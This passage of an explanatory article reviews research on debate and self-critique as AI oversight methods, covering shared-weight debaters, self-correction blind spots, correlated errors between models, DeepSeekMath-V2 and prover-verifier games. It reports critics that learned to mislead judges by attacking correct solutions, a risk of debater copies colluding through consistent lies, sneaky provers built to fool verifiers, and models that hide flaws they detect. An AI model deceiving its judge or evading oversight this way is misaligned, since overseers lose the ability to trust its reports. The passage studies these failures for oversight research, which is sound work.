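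A reader challenged this assumption in a comment on the article. If two copies race to solve different puzzles, each will spend its time on its own puzzle and won't know what the other has worked out, even if it can see the other's puzzle and thoughts. Similarly, debaters might study only their own side of the argument.

According to a reply to the comment, the idea was to share activations as well as weights, in effect using one model with two output heads, or with one head used twice. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, so they contain what one copy has worked out during the debate, whereas the weights contain what both copies learned in training. The reply added that such details mattered less, for the time being, than whether anything like debate would work at all.

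In 2018, OpenAI researchers had also suggested letting each agent see its opponent's activations from earlier turns, with a stop-gradient to keep it from learning to manipulate the opponent directly through them. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That assumes the activations reveal a lie in a form the other copy can read. Even with the stop-gradient, training still reinforces a debater whose lies win, so activation patterns that conceal lies could become more common.

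### What neither copy points out

Even perfect knowledge of its opponent doesn't help a debater catch a mistake that both copies make. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge will choose between them on grounds other than correctness, and training will reward the more persuasive version of the error.

A debater can also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and colleagues describe dishonest arguments that are too large for either side to check. Suppose such an argument contains one error, and the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge at every step. The chance that it chooses the half with the error in all of the first ten steps is about one in a thousand. Equal ability doesn't protect the honest debater, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either.

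The game is zero-sum, so deceiving the judge can't raise both copies' chances of winning. But the shared weights can still learn tricks that work on the judge whichever side is right. Training discourages a trick only if the opponent can win by exposing it. Rewarding both copies when they seem honest would make things worse. The OpenAI researchers warn that the copies could then collude by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

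### A formula for the value of different knowledge

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) works out how much debate can gain from differences in the debaters' knowledge. Young represents each possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each model can produce answers only within its own subspace. A fixed direction represents what the judge values, and answers further in that direction score higher.

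Let $K_A$ be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone. Let $\eta$ measure how much of what the judge values lies in directions that only the other model can contribute. The most that debate can add is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{K_A^2 + \eta^2} - K_A$$

For example, suppose a perfect answer scores 1 and depends equally on two facts, and each model knows a different one. Each can reach about 0.71 alone, so debate can add 0.29. If the stronger model can already reach 0.8 and $\eta$ is 0.1, debate adds 0.006. If both models have the same subspace, $\eta$ is zero and debate adds nothing. Young concludes that giving both debaters the same weights, which OpenAI presented as an advantage, removes the benefit of debate.

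The formula behind that conclusion requires a judge who scores every answer perfectly, but OpenAI proposed debate mainly for judges who can't. Although the result shows that a copy brings no new knowledge to the debate, a copy could still help such a judge by pointing out a flaw that both copies know about and the judge had missed.

Young also assumes that scores are linear, that both models' answers fit into a common space, and that the debaters play at equilibrium. Young defines the outcome of a debate as the best answer that the models' combined knowledge allows, so $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the benefit, and real debaters might achieve much less.

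Competition can discourage debaters from combining what they know. In one of Young's examples, the best answer requires knowledge from both models, but each earns a bonus for arguing its own side instead. If cooperation yields a score of 1 and mutual competition yields 0.7, cooperation breaks down once the bonus exceeds 0.3. Both debaters in this example still benefit from a better joint answer. A strictly zero-sum debate offers no shared benefit, so it gives them even less reason to combine their knowledge.

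### Training on reading comprehension

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama3-8B to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The debaters gave opening speeches at the same time, then replied to each other.

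One model generated both sides' speeches, using the same weights for each, including the adapter that training changed. The judge was a separate model, GPT-4-Turbo, which was fine-tuned on human judgements of debates and then kept fixed.

The model first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4. In self-play, it then wrote two versions of each speech for one side, and the judge's confidence at the end of the debate determined which version worked better. Training used a modified form of DPO, the comparison-based method in AdvGame. It compared only speeches for the same side, so it never compared one role's text with the other's.

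The judge was right four percentage points more often when it judged the model trained with self-play than when it judged the model that had only imitated debates. Nobody told the model which answers were correct during self-play, so the improvement came from learning to win debates.

As a control, Arnesen and colleagues trained "consultants", models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The judge's accuracy showed no clear change as the consultants became more persuasive. These are the judge's average scores over the course of training. The last two columns separate the questions according to whether the debate model, before self-play, would itself have chosen the correct answer:

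| What the judge reads | All questions | Model would choose correctly | Model would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge hearing both sides. Two consultants who never saw each other's arguments did nearly as well as debaters, and debates without replies worked as well as those with them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that copies help the judge by exposing each other's lies.

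Debate training seemed to discourage tricks. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over better to an untrained GPT-4o judge, which suggests they relied less on one judge's weaknesses.

The last column bears on the worry about shared errors. When the model would have chosen the wrong answer, the judge was still right about two thirds of the time after a debate. Making one copy defend the other answer can apparently bring out evidence the model would otherwise have overlooked. But this works only if the correct answer is already on the list. Assigning answers also trains the same weights to defend falsehoods in half of their speeches, which OpenAI's original design avoids by letting agents choose their answers.

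### Training a proposer and a critic

In a preliminary experiment in 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model that chose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. The model proposed a solution in one role and criticised it in the other. The researchers adopted this format partly because two debaters who were free to choose their own answers often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about irrelevant details.

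Qwen3-30B-A3B played both roles in self-play. A fixed judge, either a weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters or the same Qwen model without debate training, accepted or rejected each proposal without seeing the correct answer. As in SPIRAL, the algorithm compared rewards separately for each role.

Proposals became more accurate during training. With the Llama judge, they improved more than without a critic, but less than when the model was rewarded directly for correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods performed about equally well. The comparison used only one random seed per method, so the differences may not be reliable.

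The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In the version where both sides could reply, it came to attack every solution harshly, correct or not. Sometimes it said that a solution looked right, then condemned it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 steps, the Llama judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

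Using one model in both roles didn't prevent this. The critic earned its reward by getting proposals rejected, had no incentive to be honest, and always spoke last. Those are faults in the rules of the debate, and giving the two roles separate weights wouldn't fix them. The researchers had not yet run a version with a frozen critic, so it is unclear whether the proposals improved because the critic was learning.

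### Confidence against a copy

If each copy knew everything the other knew, the two should roughly agree about who is winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, to estimate their chances of winning during debates on public policy. In each of the three rounds, a model gave its estimate after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's. The researchers did not train the models, so when a model debated a copy of itself, both sides had the same fixed weights.

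| Opponent and instructions | Average confidence, first round | Average confidence, last round | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with both sides' estimates made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

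Only one side can win a debate, so well-calibrated estimates of the chance of winning would average 50% across both sides. The models' estimates were too high in nearly every condition and rose as the debates went on, even after the models had read that each side had a 50% chance.

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% confident of winning. That is too strong, because each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two card players can both reasonably expect to win if each holds a good hand. But both sides shouldn't be this confident in a third of debates, and different information can't explain an average confidence of 75%.

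Such overconfidence could be a problem for debate. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed, debaters concede objections they can't answer, and a model that always expects to win may rarely concede. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why the opponent might win, the models' confidence rose by only 3 points over the debate, compared with 11 in ordinary debates between copies.

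Models were less confident when debating copies of themselves than when debating different models, but the prompts for debates between copies also stressed that the opponent was equally capable. That wording, rather than the shared weights, could explain the lower confidence. The study also doesn't show which pairing helps a judge more. Its AI judges often disagreed with one another, and even with their own earlier verdicts on the same debate.

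Young wrote in March 2026 that no current work tested debaters with different knowledge. To compare such debaters with copies of one model, researchers would need two models that debate equally well but were trained on different data, so that a difference in skill didn't distort the result. They could have each model debate a copy of itself and then the other model, on the same questions and before the same judge. The most informative questions would be those that one model gets wrong and the other gets right, since two copies of the first model might never mention the correct answer.

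## Blind spots in self-criticism

When a model reviews its own answer, the same weights produce both the answer and the criticism. The review can therefore repeat an error in the answer and fail to catch it. Self-review still sometimes works, which is surprising at first because one might expect a model that can recognise a mistake not to make it.

Part of the explanation is that checking an answer can take less work than producing one. A finished Sudoku grid, for example, is quicker to check than to fill in. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, because a model needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it.

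The critic can also have advantages that the author lacked, and *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several that need no change to the weights. The critic can use disagreements between several attempts to decide where to look, concentrate on one claim and look up a source or redo a calculation for it, and follow a checklist drawn from past failures.

### What a shared belief costs

Suppose an author makes 100 errors and a critic misses each one with a probability of 20%, independently of why the author made it. About 20 errors survive. Now suppose that 50 of the errors come from a belief that the critic shares and never questions. All 50 survive, along with 20% of the others, which makes 60. If $s$ is the share of errors that come from shared beliefs and $m$ is the critic's miss rate on the rest, the surviving share is

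$$s + (1-s)\,m$$

When a copy of the author reviews its work, repeating the review helps only with errors that don't come from their shared false beliefs. If half the errors come from those beliefs and the copy misses 20% of the rest, one review leaves 60% of the errors, two independent reviews leave 52%, and no number of reviews gets below 50%. Without shared false beliefs, two reviews would leave 4%. A critic with none of the author's false beliefs would do better than a single review by the copy even if it missed 59% of all errors.

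Tests with planted errors can hide a network's blind spots. For example, a network might catch 80% of the random mistakes a developer inserted but only 40% of its own.

### What a model detects and what it says

A critic can also detect a flaw and fail to mention it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained one model to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws and write a critique naming one. Training these skills together was meant to let the model draw on the same information about a summary's mistakes when critiquing it as when writing it.

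To compare a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them, Saunders and colleagues generated pairs of summaries and picked the better of each pair in two ways. One method used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed, and the other used its written critiques, with people rating how serious the named flaws were. On summaries, using the estimates led to better choices than using the critiques, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. They concluded that the models had relevant knowledge they didn't put into words. On addition and a reading-comprehension test, however, the critiques worked better. Saunders and colleagues also point out that the model might recognise the style of a person who often writes flawed summaries, which would improve its estimate without giving it a flaw to name.

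The critiques were still useful. People who saw them found 45% of the flaws that others had deliberately hidden in summaries, compared with 27% for people working alone.

Those models learned to criticise by imitating people. Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning, but *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding a critic only indirectly, through how the answering model uses its feedback, can make it too cautious to correct wrong answers or so aggressive that it makes right answers wrong.

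Newer models also check their work while they write. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-review added almost nothing for the models that already checked their work while writing.

### The same error in a different place

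When a model reviews an answer in the conversation that produced it, the answer appears as its own earlier text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of this by keeping the weights and the error the same and changing only the error's position. A false statement such as "1 + 1 is 3" appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

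$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Habit seems to explain most of this blind spot. Common fine-tuning datasets contain almost no text in which the writer stops and corrects a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and fine-tuning one Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Sharing weights therefore doesn't make the blind spot inevitable.

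The main experiment, however, used errors that the tested models had not made. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch many of the rest, regardless of the apparent author.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect of context in code review. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and then rated them for correctness. In a fresh conversation, they rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches. A copy in a fresh context judged this code very well, so here the context did more harm than the shared weights.

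### Self-preference in grading

Models that grade pairs of answers often appear to favour their own, but uncertainty about the question could also explain this. A model that got a question wrong is probably unsure about it, so it might choose a wrong answer regardless of its source.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from the judge's uncertainty by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They counted only the extra probability of the judge voting for its own answer as self-preference. When they repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

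Self-preference was larger in some of the more capable judges. On AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave 37.6% of its vote to its own inferior answers, but only 4.9 percentage points of that was self-preference. Qwen2.5-32B gave 22.3% to its own inferior answers, and 11.9 points of that was self-preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference after removing stylistic clues and controlling for quality and each judge's severity, but naming the author did change the judges' scores. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it had written a patch did not by itself make the model more lenient. The effect of such labels therefore probably depends on the task.

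### What remains in a fresh context

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the weights. Six models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

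Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

A model might still recognise its own wording, so Jin and colleagues asked models that had answered wrongly to answer again without seeing their earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. The earlier text can't have caused this. Some of these images would mislead any model, but the comparison between authors suggests that many of the errors are specific to one set of weights.

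Over five rounds of self-correction, the models fixed only 1.5–5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of those answers ended up both wrong and approved.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. In their method, the model answers again to produce a rival answer, then identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy examines only that detail, without seeing either answer, and its observation determines whether the original answer stands. This lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged afresh without the original answer. Every step used the same weights, so an error that copies of a model share when answering a question need not extend to every observation relevant to it.

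### Different models with the same errors

A different model is no guarantee of different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If the models were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

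Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

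They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Better models may therefore be less independent critics of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and more agreement between models from the same company. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

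### A copy or a different critic

Lu and colleagues measured a critic's value as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of all answers and 75% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the critic came from a different model family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Even among pairs from different families, critics accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

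This comparison does not control for the strength of the author, because a strong critic's results with other families include many weaker authors, whose errors can be easier to catch. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to detect. Some of Gemini's trouble with its own work must therefore come from how subtle the errors were. Both models were also more likely to recognise their own correct solutions as correct, so using a different model as the critic, instead of a copy of the author, could cause more false alarms.

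*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between a model reviewing its own work and a different model reviewing it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Either a fresh session of Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then reviewed them with the same instructions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that matched a planted error. Claude scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

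Combining reviewers made more difference:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 42.7% |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 52.4% |

The last figure leaves out one piece because a session failed. On the same pieces, the mixed pair found 56.6%, not significantly more than GPT-5.4 alone. GPT-5.4 may have been the stronger reviewer, so the advantage over two Claude reviews doesn't show that being different helped. A weaker outside critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the copy.

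Two features of Song's experiment could bias it in opposite directions. The errors were planted, so they didn't come from Claude's own false beliefs, which a copy should be worst at catching. But many of Claude's reviews were in English, and the automatic scoring compared them with descriptions in Korean, which may have lowered Claude's score.

None of these studies compares a copy with a different critic shown to be equally strong. Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence that a copy is worse at rejecting the author's errors because they adjust for lenient judges, but they cover only medical images and small models. A stricter test would choose two critics that perform equally well on a third model's natural errors, then have each review the other's work and its own.

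### One model that writes and checks proofs

Training can improve self-criticism directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to look for faults in the mathematical proofs it writes. Before this training, the proof-writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if mostly sound and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a score $s'$, earning a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the experts' score. It could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, a *meta-verifier*, also trained on expert ratings, checked whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, then rated the analysis. Multiplying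 the verifier's reward by this rating raised the average quality of its analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

The proof-writer started from the verifier's weights. It had to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

provided the format was right. $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the writer's own score comes to it, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the written assessment. If that assessment is otherwise faultless, the rewards are:

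| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training rewards the network more for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and most for fixing it. The author and critic roles are not opposed in this setup, so their training pressures are less likely to conflict than those in an attacker-defender game.

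In this scheme, a self-assessment counts as "honest" if it agrees with the verifier's score. If the verifier misses a real flaw and scores the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0.5 gets a reward of at most 0.88, while one that claims the proof is perfect can get 1. The reward would then train the writer to share the verifier's blind spot.

The two roles also become more closely related over time. Within a round, one set of weights scores the proofs while another learns to write them. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs without human help by generating many analyses of each proof and checking the reported faults in the meta-verifier role. If no fault was confirmed, the proof counted as correct. More analyses make a chance oversight less likely, but a proof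 with a flaw that the model never recognises would still enter the next round's training data labelled as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

Experts also graded the final competition proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grading. One model wrote and checked all the proofs during the search. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its attempts. The results show that one network can learn to write and check proofs to a high standard, but they don't show whether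 using one network for both tasks helped, because there was no comparison with separate networks.

### A separate verifier for two provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), one language model plays two provers under different prompts. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions to school mathematics problems that convince a verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earns them for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier, which acts as the critic, is a separate, smaller model that shares no weights with the provers.

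Known answers determine which solutions are correct, so the sneaky prover can earn a reward for an error that no model in the game would have noticed. The verifier later trains on that error with the right label. DeepSeekMath-V2's last rounds had no such outside check on correctness.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. This might have happened only because the sneaky prover shared weights with the helpful one, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained sneaky provers on their own. These too took longer to fool later verifiers than earlier ones, which suggests that the verifiers had improved. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work, though that prover was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer.

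The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, which Kirchner and colleagues tentatively attribute to the weights it shared with the sneaky prover. Training a helpful prover alone under the same reward would test that explanation.

The size of the verifier mattered as well. Training worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When the verifier was as large as the prover, later rounds no longer made the verifier more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, although they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result. If they are right, a critic can have its own weights and still be too similar to the author to learn from the author's deceptions.
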